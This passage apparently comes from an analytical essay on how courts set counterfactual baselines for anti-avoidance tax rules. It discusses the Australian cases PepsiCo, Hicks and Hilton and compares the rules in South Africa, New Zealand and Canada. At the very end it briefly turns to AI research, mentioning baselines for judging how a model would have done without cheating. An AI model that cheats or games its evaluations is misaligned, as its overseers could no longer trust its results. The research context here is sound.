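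DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that the Tax Office stresses that the taxpayer bears the onus of ruling out every reasonable alternative. The Tax Office also plans to seek evidence about pricing in future cases. Such evidence might have helped in *PepsiCo*, because an inflated concentrate price would have suggested that Schweppes was paying for something else as well. Corrs Chambers Westgarth cautioned that pricing evidence would not prove that the parties had agreed on a royalty.

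The Tax Office's most important claim is that an alternative need not "reproduce entirely or replicate" the substance or consequences of the scheme. An exact copy would produce the same tax, so a rule that required one would "neuter Part IVA".

If the baseline has to copy every feature on which the tax depends, its tax result always equals the actual one, so the benefit is always zero. The Commissioner's lawyers had used *Hart* to make the same point. On PepsiCo's argument, they said, the baseline for the couple's loan would have to keep the unusual allocation between the home and investment parts, so there would be no extra deduction. The minority rejected a similar argument that a scheme without a royalty can have only alternatives without one. If that were right, they said, the diverted profits tax "could never operate".

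Corrs Chambers Westgarth accepted that the majority had not required an alternative to replicate the scheme exactly, but thought the Tax Office had played down how much similarity the majority did require. The majority had said that an alternative "should correspond to the substance of the scheme", and had treated a seemingly small change in the agreements as fundamental. The minority used the same phrase from the Explanatory Memorandum, but took it to mean only that the alternative and the scheme should "generally accord" in their commercial essence.

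Part IVA could still apply in some cases even if the alternative had to match the scheme's commercial substance exactly. Tax often depends on legal form, so two transactions with the same substance can be taxed differently. A direct sale of the owner's asset, for example, is commercially identical to her staged sale but still adds 100 to her income. The Tax Office's warning is more persuasive where tax depends on substance, as with royalties, which the Act defines to include payments "however described or computed". A deal in which Schweppes pays for the brands is commercially different from one in which it does not, so requiring a strict match would rule out a taxed alternative. The minority avoided this problem because they found that the actual payments included a royalty, so their alternative only had to change who received it.

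### Too narrow and too broad

The two extremes are easy to construct from the same agreements:

| Description of the substance | What could match it | Possible diverted profits tax |
|---|---|---|
| Schweppes bought concentrate from the nominated subsidiary, used the brands and paid no royalty | Only the actual agreements | 0 |
| Schweppes paid the PepsiCo group for what it needed to make and sell the drinks | The same payments, with part for the brands | About $18 million |
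| The PepsiCo group earned $240 million from its brands in Australia | A trade mark licence, with the whole amount as a royalty | $96 million |

The first description treats the absence of a royalty as part of the deal's substance, so a baseline can never include one. Any taxpayer could do the same by including the tax-saving feature in the description of the deal. The majority reached nearly the same result, but for a reason that does not apply to every scheme. They found that the parties had really exchanged the brand rights for something else. The owner could not say the same about her chain of companies, which gave neither her nor the buyer anything apart from the tax saving.

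The last description omits the concentrate. It would allow the Commissioner to replace the agreements with a bare licence and claim 40 per cent of everything Schweppes paid. Schweppes would then have the right to sell Pepsi but no concentrate to make it from, and PepsiCo would lose a business that depended on supplying the concentrate and controlling its quality. If a description this broad were acceptable, almost any transaction that earned the same money would qualify, and the Commissioner could choose the one with the most tax. The majority and the minority would both reject such an alternative, because it neither resembles what the parties did nor preserves the results they wanted.

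Between these extremes, a useful test for each feature is whether any party would have paid to keep it if there were no income tax. The couple in *Hart* would have had no reason to pay for unusual repayment terms that only increased a deduction, so the baseline can leave those terms out. Schweppes certainly would have paid to keep its supply of concentrate. But the test does not settle *PepsiCo*. On the Commissioner's view, nobody would have paid to keep the concentrate price free of a royalty, because the total payment was the same either way. The majority would answer that a royalty could not come out of that total unless the subsidiary sold its concentrate too cheaply.

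Several transactions may fit even a description of sensible breadth, and they may produce different amounts of tax. The Tax Office reads a passing remark by the majority as accepting that more than one alternative can be reasonable, but DLA Piper notes that this conflicts with *Hicks*, a Full Court case the Commissioner lost in 2025.

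## Choosing among several reasonable baselines

Suppose a court finds three reasonable alternatives to the owner's staged sale. They would have added 100, 60 and 20 to her taxable income, and the court thinks the second was the most likely. Section 177C requires an amount, so the court needs a rule for getting from three figures to one. Three rules are available:

- most likely: tax benefit = income on the likeliest reasonable alternative − income in fact
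- lowest: tax benefit = min(income on each reasonable alternative) − income in fact
- highest: tax benefit = max(income on each reasonable alternative) − income in fact

Her income in fact was 0, so the benefit is 60, 20 or 100. The choice of rule also determines what a taxpayer has to prove in order to owe nothing:

| Rule | A taxpayer with no income in fact wins by proving that |
|---|---|
| Most likely | the likeliest reasonable alternative was untaxed |
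| Lowest | at least one reasonable alternative was untaxed |
| Highest | no reasonable alternative was taxed |

A rule that picks the most likely alternative fits the word "expected" in section 177C best. But a court must ignore income tax when it judges the alternatives, and two plain transactions may differ only in their tax. The owner would obviously choose the transaction that added 60 over the one that added 100, but a court that ignores her reason may be unable to say which was more likely. A rule that picks the lowest-tax alternative leaves her free to use the plain transaction with the least tax, as any other seller could, though it also rewards a taxpayer whose lawyers can construct one low-tax alternative years later. A rule that picks the highest-tax alternative removes that reward, but it can tax her more heavily than a seller who chose the lower-tax plain transaction from the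 start.

Section 177CB does not name any of these rules. Two decisions nine months apart, *Hicks* and *Hilton*, point to different ones.

### The City Beach loans

In *Commissioner of Taxation v Hicks* (Derrington, Feutrill and Hespe, 2025), the Full Court heard a dispute over City Beach, a streetwear retailer. Melville Hicks and Carmelo Ierna had run the business since 1985 through a trust divided into units. Almost all the units dated from before 20 September 1985, when Australia began to tax capital gains, so their owners could sell them without paying that tax.

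Each year's profits passed through family trusts to companies the two men controlled. Those companies lent money back to the men and their property trusts. Australian law treats such loans as dividends unless they carry interest and run for no more than seven years. By June 2016 the loans totalled about A$52 million, and the trial judge found that the borrowers could no longer put off repaying them.

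The restructure began in May 2016, when the unitholders swapped their units for shares in a new company, Methuselah Holdings, under a concession that passed the units' tax exemption on to the shares. In June Methuselah cancelled some of the shares, and in return it owed A$26 million each to Mr Ierna and the trustee of a Hicks family trust. They then cleared the loans by assigning these debts to the companies that had lent the money. Unless Part IVA or a separate provision on returns of capital applied, nobody owed income tax on the A$52 million.

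On the Commissioner's baseline, Mastergrove, one of the lending companies, would have paid the two men a dividend of A$52 million. They would have used it to clear the loans and owed some tax on it. On the taxpayers' baseline, the unitholders would have sold their units to Methuselah for A$23 million in shares and a debt of A$52 million, then used the debt to clear the loans as they actually did. Mr Ierna's units were exempt and Mr Hicks owned none personally, so neither man would have had extra income.

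### An alternative the taxpayers had turned down

The taxpayers' baseline resembled a proposal their accountants had made in 2014. The two men had not gone ahead with it, and the Commissioner argued that an alternative they had rejected could not be reasonable. Derrington and colleagues replied that the reason for rejecting an alternative matters more than the fact that it was rejected.

The men had not thought the problem urgent in 2014, but by 2016 it was. They had also worried that selling the units to a new company would lose the exemption and expose future gains to tax, but section 177CB(4)(b) requires a court to disregard that income tax result. Their last concern was state stamp duty, which is not an income tax, but the 2016 restructure incurred substantial duty anyway.

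Parliament aimed paragraph (b) at taxpayers, but it helped the taxpayers in *Hicks*, because tax was a large part of the reason their untaxed baseline was unattractive.

The Commissioner also argued that any baseline had to keep the swap of units for shares, because he had defined the scheme to begin after Methuselah acquired the units. The court held that, under the reconstruction approach, a baseline may also change related transactions outside the scheme if the evidence supports it, and the Commissioner cannot prevent this by defining the scheme narrowly. His argument would be right under the annihilation approach, which preserves every event outside the scheme. The court also found that the baseline matched the scheme in substance, since both used the value of the City Beach trust to repay the loans.

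### What the court left undecided

The Full Court upheld the trial judge's finding that the unitholders would have sold their units to Methuselah. That finding was enough to meet the taxpayers' burden of proof, so the court did not decide whether the dividend was also a reasonable alternative.

A dividend might have been a reasonable baseline. Derrington and colleagues disagreed with several of the reasons for rejecting it. The trial judge had thought Mastergrove had guaranteed debts to the group's bank, but the evidence did not support this. The taxpayers had said they lacked the cash to pay tax on a dividend, but the court held that it had to ignore that difficulty. It also doubted that a small change in Mr Ierna's personal shareholding mattered when he and Mr Hicks controlled all the companies involved.

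Alvarez & Marsal's *Not Everything Is a Dividend* (2026), a consulting firm's commentary, reads the decision as suggesting that one reasonable alternative without a tax benefit may be enough, which would be the lowest rule. The judgment also supports a narrower reading, because the court accepted a finding about what *would* have happened, which is the kind of finding the most likely rule uses. The highest rule fits badly on either reading, because it would have required the court to decide whether the taxed dividend was also reasonable, instead of stopping at the untaxed sale of units.

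The Commissioner sought leave to appeal, and six judges of the High Court of Australia disposed of the application on 9 April 2026 (*Commissioner of Taxation v Hicks Beneficiary Pty Ltd*, 2026). According to Alvarez & Marsal, they refused leave because the appeal raised no issue of principle. Like the refusal in *AXA*, this was not a ruling on the law, so the Tax Office could keep arguing that more than one alternative can be reasonable.

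### A hotel sale with a large debt

*Hilton*, which the Federal Court of Australia decided on 9 September 2026, concerned a valuable hotel and a debt that made it look cheap. In 2015 the Hilton group sold the hotel, in Sydney, for about A$442 million and kept the right to manage it for 50 years. The buyer acquired it by buying the only share in Admiral Holdings Australia, which held the hotel and owed about A$420 million to the taxpayer, another group company called Hilton International Australia.

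The buyer paid the A$420 million directly to the taxpayer to clear Admiral's debt. It paid Admiral's parent in Luxembourg A$22 million for the share itself, plus an adjustment of about A$7 million. Repayment of a loan is not income, so the taxpayer had no taxable gain. The Luxembourg company declared a gain of about A$21 million. The Commissioner added A$173,300,032 to the taxpayer's income.

Both sides agreed that the reconstruction approach applied. The Commissioner proposed three alternatives and the taxpayer proposed one, and they agreed on the tax result of each (figures in A$ million):

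| Alternative | Proposed by | Proceeds | Cost base | Gain | Added to the taxpayer's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the hotel and its business directly | Commissioner | 437.9 | 258.7 | 179.2 | 173.3 |
| Sell an older holding company | Commissioner | 449.0 | 269.9 | 179.2 | 173.3 |
| Sell a newly formed company | Commissioner | 449.0 | 269.9 | 179.2 | 173.3 |
| Sell Admiral after clearing its debt | Taxpayer | 449.0 | 335.7 | 113.3 | 0 |

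The direct sale has lower proceeds and a lower cost base because the calculation leaves about A$11.2 million of depreciating assets out of both. The gain is A$179,159,714.50 in all three of the Commissioner's alternatives. Subtracting the taxpayer's A$5,859,682 of losses from earlier years leaves A$173,300,032.50.

In the taxpayer's alternative, the group would have put A$420 million of new share capital into Admiral to pay off the debt, and the buyer would then have paid the full price for the shares. But the new capital would have raised the cost base of those shares, so the Luxembourg company's gain would have been A$113.3 million. Section 177C counts only the taxpayer's own income, as it did in *Futuris*. On this baseline there was therefore no tax benefit, even though the group as a whole would have declared A$92 million more than it actually did.

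### Why the judge accepted the taxed alternatives

Justice Younan began by describing the substance of the scheme as a quick, low-risk sale of the hotel and its business to an outsider for a high price, which let the group repay debts and keep long-term management rights. The taxpayer wanted the description to include the sale of a share in a company, but she treated the choice of a share sale as evidence of purpose instead. This allowed the direct sale to count as an alternative.

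The taxpayer argued that a direct sale would have been much more complicated. Five companies would have had to sell, and the buyer would have had to take over almost 40 supplier agreements and seven leases. The buyer might also have reopened the management agreement. The Commissioner answered that the real sale had required much of the same work, because the group had first moved the hotel and its contracts into Admiral. The buyer had also sought wholesale changes to the management agreement, although the group had signed it in advance. Most Australian hotels are sold directly, and the buyer itself sold the hotel that way in 2022. The judge accepted that a direct sale was reasonable.

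The older holding company was less appealing to sell because it was 14 years old and owned a chain of 13 American companies left over from earlier borrowing. The Commissioner's own expert, David Harper, said he would have tried to talk the group out of using it. The judge still found selling it a reasonable alternative, because Admiral had also taken on old liabilities and the hotel was a trophy asset in a seller's market. Corrs Chambers Westgarth argued that she may have lowered the threshold by accepting an alternative that neither expert supported. The criticism is a little harsh, since Harper did think such a sale would have succeeded, but the finding shows that an alternative can be reasonable even when it is far from likely.

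She thought the newly formed company was the best of the alternatives. It would have had no debts and no history, so the buyer would have had the least to investigate. The taxpayer objected that forming it would take time and money. That objection was weak coming from a global group that had formed a Luxembourg company in February 2015 to act as the seller.

The taxpayer's evidence had gaps. Its expert, Dean Dransfield, preferred a sale of Admiral because he thought it had little history, but he had not received more than a quarter of the documents that the group had shared with the buyer. He also believed that Admiral had only one debt. A Hilton executive gave his opinion of the alternatives but did not explain how his experience led him to it, so the judge took it only as evidence of what he believed. A commentary on Mondaq by the advisory firm KordaMentha called the evidence "decisive".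 The taxpayer had considered a direct sale at the time and rejected it. Justice Younan gave more weight to the reason for the rejection than to the rejection itself, which agrees with the approach in *Hicks*, although the judge did not cite that case.

### From several alternatives to one amount

The taxpayer argued that the court had to identify a single alternative, the commercially preferable one. It relied on the test in *Peabody*, which refers to a prediction of the events that "would have taken place". It also argued that if several alternatives counted and each gave a different amount, the Act would provide no basis for choosing among them, and the result would be "taxation by discretion".

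Justice Younan of the Federal Court of Australia preferred the Commissioner's reading. Section 177CB refers to "a reasonable alternative", not "the" reasonable alternative. In *PepsiCo*, the majority had written of a "postulate or postulates", and the minority had written of a range of postulates. *Peabody* involved only one proposed baseline and predated section 177CB. A reasonable expectation requires more than a possibility, but she held that it does not require a probability.

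On her approach, a court asks whether the taxpayer's income would have been higher under any reasonable alternative. If there are several, the one with the highest income determines the tax benefit. This answers the complaint about discretion because it gives a definite figure. But section 177F allows the Commissioner to cancel all or part of a benefit, so the final bill could still depend on an official's choice.

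Her textual argument is fairly weak, since a court that picks one alternative has also found "a reasonable alternative". She also said that a prediction could include more than one event "assuming that the events are not mutually exclusive". The alternatives in *Hilton* were mutually exclusive because the group could sell the hotel to this buyer only once, so a court could reasonably consider several of the sales possible but could not expect them all to happen.

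The taxpayer's position also had a difficulty. If a group has three equally good ways to sell a hotel, no single way is more likely than not. But if all three add A$173.3 million to its income, a court can be confident about the amount without knowing which sale would have happened. Section 177C concerns the amount, and in *RCI* the Full Court had found for the taxpayer without choosing among several untaxed courses. A court looking for the most likely alternative could therefore group alternatives that have the same tax result and ask which amount was most likely.

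Grouping does not help when the amounts differ. If the owner would most likely have added 60 to her income, the highest rule still taxes her on 100. The judges in *RCI* objected to the same consequence of the gateway reading, but Justice Younan could say that Parliament had since changed the test.

### The three rules applied to the hotel

The table applies the three rules to the agreed figures, in A$ million, with and without the taxpayer's alternative:

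| Rule | Commissioner's three alternatives only | All four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely, on the judge's ranking | 173.3 | 173.3 |
| Lowest | 173.3 | 0 |
| Highest | 173.3 | 173.3 |

The judge did not need the highest rule to reach her result. She said she did not have to decide whether the Act requires a single alternative, because she had found at least one reasonable alternative. If she had to choose, she said, she would choose the sale of a new company, which gives the same A$173.3 million. Her comments on the highest rule may influence later cases, but a court that disagrees with them could still reach the same result in *Hilton*.

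The taxpayer could have reduced the benefit to zero only by persuading the court to adopt the lowest rule or by proving that the sale of a debt-free Admiral was the most likely alternative. Either way, the court would have had to accept that sale as a possible baseline.

After finding a tax benefit, the judge still had to consider purpose. Admiral's debts had worried the buyer, who required extra warranties and moved the hotel out of Admiral within a month of the purchase. This made it hard to believe that the group had used Admiral for commercial convenience. McElwain, Geale and colleagues (2026), in *Commissioner of Taxation successful in the Federal Court of Australia*, also point to an internal memorandum saying that the group had chosen the structure "for tax reasons". The judge found that the dominant purpose was to obtain the tax benefit, and dismissed the appeal.

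### An alternative that is itself avoidance

Justice Younan thought that selling a debt-free Admiral would have been commercially reasonable. Harper had said that this had no particular disadvantages compared with the real sale and would have been slightly simpler for the buyer to investigate. But Justice Younan rejected it as the baseline because it was itself a scheme to avoid tax.

Without such an exclusion, taxpayers could defend each of two avoidance schemes by naming the other as the alternative. Suppose the owner could avoid tax on her asset by route A or route B, each of which adds nothing to her income. She uses route A, and when the Commissioner challenges it, she says she would otherwise have used route B. Her tax benefit is 0 − 0 = 0. Another owner uses route B and names route A as the alternative, with the same result. Neither calculation includes the plain sale, which would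 have added 100.

The judge in the Federal Court of Australia called it paradoxical to assume that one scheme had not happened by assuming that another had. She also saw a risk of endless inquiry. A court would measure the first scheme's benefit against the tax result of the second, which Part IVA might cancel. The court would then need a baseline for the second scheme, which might be a third scheme.

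In reply, the taxpayer relied on the text of section 177CB(4)(b), which requires a court to disregard any result in relation to the operation of the Act that an alternative would achieve. It argued that because Part IVA is in the Act, the court should ignore whether Part IVA might apply to the alternative. The literal words support this argument. The judge relied instead on the paragraph's purpose, which concerned tax costs. An intention to avoid tax is not a tax cost, so she held that the paragraph did not require her to ignore it. Her reading fits the history better, since one of the government's complaints in 2013 was that taxpayers escaped Part IVA by saying they would have used a different scheme.

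Excluding avoidance schemes as baselines matters only if the rule selects the most likely baseline or the one with the lowest tax. If it selects the one with the highest tax, a scheme with little or no tax doesn't affect the result, because it cannot reduce the maximum. Justice Younan therefore had two answers to the taxpayer's alternative, and either would have been enough.

### The circularity, and who must prove the point

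The exclusion returns the court to its original problem of finding a baseline. To decide whether the alternative is itself a Part IVA scheme, the court must ask whether that alternative produces a tax benefit, which requires a baseline of its own.

The judge recognised this, and recorded the Commissioner's solution, which was to test the taxpayer's alternative against the others. Compared with a direct sale, the sale of a debt-free Admiral would have kept A$173.3 million out of the taxpayer's income. This test avoids the circularity so long as at least one alternative is plainly free of avoidance, as the direct sale was. If every proposed alternative saved tax in some unusual way, a court would have no suitable alternative to compare the others with.

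Corrs Chambers Westgarth described the test as a "mini-Part IVA analysis" of each alternative. KordaMentha pointed out on Mondaq that a low tax result alone does not exclude an alternative. The alternative may still be reasonable if Part IVA would not apply to it. A court must therefore decide the dominant purpose of a transaction that nobody carried out. On some of the eight matters in section 177D, such as timing, the court's only evidence is the list of steps that lawyers wrote for the trial.

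Justice Younan relied on the debt-free alternative's likeness to the real sale instead of working through the eight matters for it. She accepted the Commissioner's description of the two as "two sides of the same coin". Both used Admiral and a Luxembourg seller. In the real sale, the debt reduced the price of the share, and in the alternative, the capital that replaced the debt raised the cost base. She first wrote that Part IVA "could apply" to the alternative, and shortly afterwards made the considerably stronger statement that she had found it to be a Part IVA scheme.

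The difference may not have mattered, because she placed the burden of proof on the taxpayer. Following an earlier Full Court decision, she held that a taxpayer must show both that its alternative was reasonable and that Part IVA would not have applied to it. This burden is heavy because even a taxpayer who knows its own affairs has no facts about the purpose of a sale that never took place. But the taxpayer chose the alternative and specified its steps, so it is fair to ask for a commercial reason for each one.

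The Commissioner's task is easier because he can put forward several alternatives, as he did in *Hilton*, and under the highest rule only one of them has to survive. The taxpayer must defeat every alternative that would have produced more tax, and it still loses if the evidence reveals another.

### Whether both decisions can stand

*Hilton* does not mention *Hicks*, perhaps because the parties filed their last submissions in October 2025, before the Full Court decided *Hicks* in December. The omission matters because a single judge of the Federal Court must normally follow the Full Court.

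The results are compatible. In A$ million, the rules give these benefits:

| Rule | *Hicks* (for each man) | *Hilton* |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0 | 173.3 |
| Lowest, leaving out avoidance schemes | 0 | 173.3 |
| Highest | About 26 before tax credits if the dividend was reasonable, otherwise 0 | 173.3 |

The first two rules explain both outcomes. The second row assumes that the sale of units in *Hicks* would not itself have been avoidance. The Full Court's summary of the Commissioner's arguments includes no claim that it would have been, but under *Hilton* the taxpayers might have had to prove that it would not have been.

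The reasoning is harder to reconcile. If the highest rule is correct, the Full Court in *Hicks* was wrong to find for the taxpayers without deciding whether the dividend was reasonable. Corrs Chambers Westgarth suggested that the cases differ mainly in how broadly each court described the scheme's substance. That explains why so many alternatives were available in *Hilton*, but not what a court should do when a taxed alternative and an untaxed one both match the substance, as they may have in *Hicks*.

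Although their firm acted for the Commissioner, who won, McElwain and colleagues wrote that the ruling on multiple alternatives arguably goes further than *PepsiCo* and that lawyers will have to consider it in light of *Hicks*. Until a higher court settles the question, *Hicks* has the greater authority. The safest reading of *Hicks* is that the baseline is the most likely alternative, because the court there made a finding about what would have happened.

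On 28 October 2026, Corrs Chambers Westgarth still referred only to a "potential appeal" in *Hilton*. The case would not be ideal for settling whether to use the most likely amount or the highest. All three taxed alternatives give the same figure, so an appeal court could uphold the assessment without choosing.

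## Anti-avoidance rules that set the baseline differently

Section 177C defines a tax benefit by reference to what would have happened without the scheme, so Australian judges have to decide what that was. South Africa, New Zealand and Canada also have general anti-avoidance rules for income tax, but their courts make different comparisons.

### South Africa: the same deal without its avoidance features

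South Africa's rule, in sections 80A to 80L of its Income Tax Act, applies when an arrangement produces a tax benefit, its sole or main purpose was to obtain that benefit, and it has at least one listed defect, such as a lack of commercial substance. The Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, first interpreted the rule's current version in April 2026, in *Absa Bank Ltd v Commissioner for the South African Revenue Service*.

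Between 2011 and 2015, Absa and a subsidiary invested about R1.9 billion in preference shares issued by a company in the Macquarie banking group. Preference shares pay a dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and these dividends were exempt from tax. According to Warneke's *The ABSA case*, the money passed through a second company to a trust, which lent it to another Macquarie company. The trust used the interest on that loan to acquire interest on Brazilian government bonds, which was exempt under a tax treaty. The exempt income then passed back up the chain to Absa. Absa said it knew nothing of the arrangement beyond its own investment.

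According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the majority assessed the arrangement without its avoidance features and saw what remained as a loan from Absa that earned taxable interest. Justice Rogers, the only dissenter, removed just the swap into Brazilian interest. The second company would then have owed tax on ordinary interest and had less to pass on, but Absa's dividends would still have been exempt. De la Rey, Lockem and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAAR Bites the Hand That Feeds* that, on his baseline, the comparison is between two amounts of exempt income.

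Suppose the loan earned interest of 100, the tax rate was 28 per cent, and nobody along the chain took a fee:

| What a court removes | Tax owed by the second company | Tax owed by Absa | Absa keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The Brazilian swap (Rogers) | 28 | 0 | 72 |
| The swap and the preference shares (majority) | 0 | 28 | 72 |

The lost tax is 28 on either baseline, and Absa is 28 better off than it would have been, but the judges disagreed about whose tax it was. The majority also held that the revenue service could assess any party to an avoidance arrangement, even one that had not obtained the benefit, so on their view Absa would have lost anyway.

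Warneke, a tax partner and associate professor, finds the loan unconvincing as a baseline. Investors routinely choose preference shares over loans, and the majority had itself said that a taxpayer may choose the most tax-efficient way to reach a given commercial result. The majority answered that the preference shares were part of the avoidance planning. *When ignorance is no defence*, a note by the law firm Webber Wentzel, suggests a better defence of the result. According to the note, the arrangement protected Absa's return and shielded Absa from the risks shareholders normally bear, so its position was close to a lender's. The firm sees little danger for someone who buys preference shares in an operating business and takes a real risk on its profits.

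But the majority also had to put a loan in place of the preference shares, because removing the shares alone would have left Absa with no investment. *South Africa's Constitutional Court Rules Ignorance Does Not Preclude Application of GAAR*, a report from the tax research body IBFD, describes the loan as how Absa's investment would otherwise have been structured. That sounds like a prediction under Australia's rule, though nobody had shown that Absa would have made such a loan.

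### A dividend just before a sale

The next case came in July 2026, and Garven, Bouwer and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Bowmans, call it the first reported judgment to apply the South African rule to dividend stripping. The Tax Court of South Africa's *Company AF (Pty) Ltd v Commissioner for the South African Revenue Service* (2026) concerned seven companies that owned most of a self-storage business. A property group wanted to buy all of it. An ordinary sale of the shares would have attracted capital gains tax, so the sellers' tax adviser proposed a different route, which the parties completed in February 2017:

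1. The storage company declared a distribution of R274.7 million, equal to its entire value, nearly all of it as a dividend.
2. The buyer paid the storage company R280.3 million for new shares, which gave it 99.99 per cent of the company.
3. The storage company used this money to pay the dividend.
4. The sellers sold their old shares, now almost worthless, to the buyer for R1,000.

The dividend was exempt because the sellers were companies, and the sale for R1,000 produced almost no gain.

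The sellers offered Project Marbles as their baseline. This was a plan they had been working on before the buyer approached them, to bring in new investors and let some owners take out part of their money without incurring capital gains tax. The managing director testified that he would not have recommended the sale if it had incurred that tax, and he and his cousin controlled enough votes to block it. The judge accepted this evidence as truthful. RCI had won its Australian appeal in 2011 without any direct testimony about what it would have done.

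In South Africa the testimony made no difference. The judge read *Absa* as requiring a comparison with the arrangement the sellers carried out, "shorn of the features whose only operation is fiscal". Without the dividend and the new shares, that arrangement was a sale at full value, in which the sellers gave up the whole business for cash from the buyer. Project Marbles would have left them invested and in control. An Australian court would probably reject Project Marbles as an alternative today for the same reason, since a reasonable alternative must broadly match what the scheme achieved apart from tax.

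The sellers objected that calling the transaction a sale assumed the conclusion in dispute. The judge replied that the flow of money, the change of control and the parties' documents established what had happened. The managing director had told shareholders in a circular that the buyer was "buying the shares". The judge's reply is a good answer on the facts, but a court still needs a way to tell which features only save tax. The judge looked for any commercial advantage that a direct purchase would not have delivered, and found none. The judge was therefore already using the direct purchase as a baseline before removing anything.

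Removing the dividend and the new shares doesn't by itself produce a taxable gain, because the sellers' actual price for their old shares was R1,000. The Australian annihilation approach doesn't let a court add events, so it would leave a sale at that price. The South African judge instead treated the sellers' dividend as the price of their shares. This is a kind of reconstruction, but it gives the court less room to invent facts, because the parties, the business and the cash stay the same.

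Holding the cash constant is an assumption. In August 2016 the managing director wrote that shareholders would reject any deal without a premium at least comparable to the capital gains tax. In a taxed sale, the shareholders might have obtained a higher price or refused to sell. Either possibility could matter a lot if the baseline is a prediction, but not if it is a description of the actual deal.

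The judge treated the amount as a separate matter:

taxable gain = value received for the shares − cost of the shares

The scheme included a tiny return of capital, R599, which reduced the cost of the shares to nil for tax purposes. Once the court disregarded that step, the original cost came back into the calculation and reduced the gain. The sellers had dropped their challenge to the figures, so the judge did not work out the tax.

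The test may be harder to apply to a simpler structure. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that a court might distinguish a case in which the buyer pays for new shares and the company uses the money to buy back the old ones, without a separate dividend. The sellers would then leave the company through the buy-back, so a court could not remove it as an extra step and would have to replace it with a sale.

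### New Zealand: what Parliament contemplated

New Zealand's rule makes a tax avoidance arrangement void against the tax authority, much as Australia's old section 260 did. In *Ben Nevis Forestry Ventures Ltd v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2008), the Supreme Court set out how to recognise such an arrangement. Investors in a forestry scheme had claimed deductions for a licence premium they would not have to pay for 50 years. The court held that a judge should first check that the taxpayer has used a specific provision within its intended scope. The judge should then consider the whole arrangement in a commercially and economically realistic way, and decide whether it uses the provision as Parliament contemplated.

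The Supreme Court of New Zealand applied this test to a loan in *Frucor Suntory New Zealand Limited v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2022). A New Zealand company in the Danone food group borrowed NZ$204 million from Deutsche Bank for five years and paid NZ$66 million of interest, which it deducted. At the end of the loan, the bank would take shares in the company instead of repayment. Danone's Singapore company had paid the bank NZ$149 million at the outset to buy those shares. The bank had therefore advanced only NZ$55 million net, and the "interest" repaid that sum with a return. The majority held that the company was mostly repaying debt, while Parliament had allowed the deduction for interest.

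To reach that finding, the judges needed to know the purpose of the deduction and who had really paid what to whom, but not how Danone would otherwise have raised the money. Parliamentary contemplation is a standard for judging the arrangement, and a judge can apply it without constructing a hypothetical alternative transaction.

The finding does not determine an amount, however. A separate section lets the Commissioner of Inland Revenue adjust the taxpayer's income to counteract the tax advantage. When doing so, the Commissioner may consider the income and deductions the taxpayer would have had, or might be expected to have had, without the arrangement. This wording is close to that of section 177C.

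In *Frucor* the Commissioner allowed deductions only for payments above NZ$55 million. That baseline is a loan of NZ$55 million which the company repaid in instalments. The table compares it with two hypothetical baselines at the same interest rate of 6.5 per cent, in NZ$ million over five years:

| Baseline | Deductible interest | Deductions to disallow |
|---|---|---|
| A loan of 55, repaid in instalments | 11 | 55 |
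| The company keeps a loan of 148 that it already had from another Danone company | 48 | 18 |
| An ordinary loan of 204 | 66 | 0 |

The first baseline follows the actual cash, as the South African comparison does, and the Supreme Court upheld the Commissioner's adjustment for the two years in dispute. The second has some basis, because the company did owe that NZ$148 million before the bank's loan, although the court inferred that the group had always meant the debt to be temporary. A judge could be certain that the arrangement was avoidance and still have to choose among these figures. The penalties also depended on the choice. At the 33 per cent company tax rate, the NZ$1,786,555 penalty for 2006 is half the tax on that year's disallowed deductions.

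### Canada: a reasonable alternative, then a test of abuse

Canada's rule, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, replaced an earlier provision that had proved ineffective (Cassidy, 2018, *To GAAR or Not to GAAR-That is the Question*). A court begins with the tax benefit, as in Australia. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a deduction is enough to show a benefit, because it reduces tax, but that in other cases a judge may have to compare the transaction with an alternative arrangement. It held in *Copthorne* (2011) that the alternative must be one the taxpayer might reasonably have carried out but for the tax benefit. This resembles the Australian reconstruction approach, though section 245 has no equivalent of section 177CB, which sets out the taxes judges must ignore. For section 245 to apply, the transaction must also abuse the provisions it relies on. In *Deans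 Knight*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2023) judged abuse by the object, spirit and purpose of a limit on the use of a company's old losses, an inquiry much like New Zealand's.

### RCI under each rule

RCI's American subsidiary paid it a tax-exempt dividend before RCI transferred its shares in the subsidiary within its group. The dividend lowered the shares' value and so reduced RCI's taxable gain by A$478 million. The table assumes that each country taxed the gain and exempted the dividend, as Australia did in 1998.

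| Rule | Finding avoidance | Measuring the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Australia before 2013 (actual result) | Failed, because the court found no tax benefit | 0 |
| South Africa | Depends on whether the dividend did anything apart from saving tax, and on purpose | A$478m if the court strips out the dividend and keeps the transfer |
| New Zealand | Depends on whether Parliament contemplated this use of the exemption | A$478m if the baseline includes the transfer, otherwise 0 |
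| Canada | Requires a baseline with more tax, and an abuse of the exemption | A$478m if RCI might reasonably have made the transfer without the dividend, otherwise 0 |

RCI's winning argument, that it would never have made the transfer at full tax cost, would fail in South Africa, but RCI might still win there. In *Company AF* the judge contrasted the sellers' dividend, which left the storage company worth as much as before, with a genuine one, which takes out accumulated value and leaves the company poorer. RCI's dividend did leave its subsidiary much poorer, but the profit behind it came from a revaluation and most of the money came from a group loan, so it falls somewhere between the two.

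In New Zealand, the tax-cost argument would be irrelevant to whether RCI had avoided tax, but it could become relevant when the Commissioner set the amount. In Canada, it would arise at the start, when a reasonable alternative is chosen.

All of these rules need a baseline once someone has to calculate the tax, because the taxpayer's return supplies only one of the two figures needed. New Zealand's courts can find avoidance without predicting anything. South Africa's courts can also measure the benefit without prediction, but only if they agree on how to describe the actual deal, and in *Absa* they did not. A fixed penalty would need no measurement, but RCI would then pay the same whether its dividend had removed a gain of A$10 million or A$478 million.

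## Baselines already used in AI research

Matching a penalty to what someone gained requires measuring the gain against a baseline. Researchers who train and test AI systems have also had to pick baselines to work out what an agent disturbed, whether a decision harmed anyone, and how well a model would have done without cheating.

### Side effects and the vase on the conveyor belt

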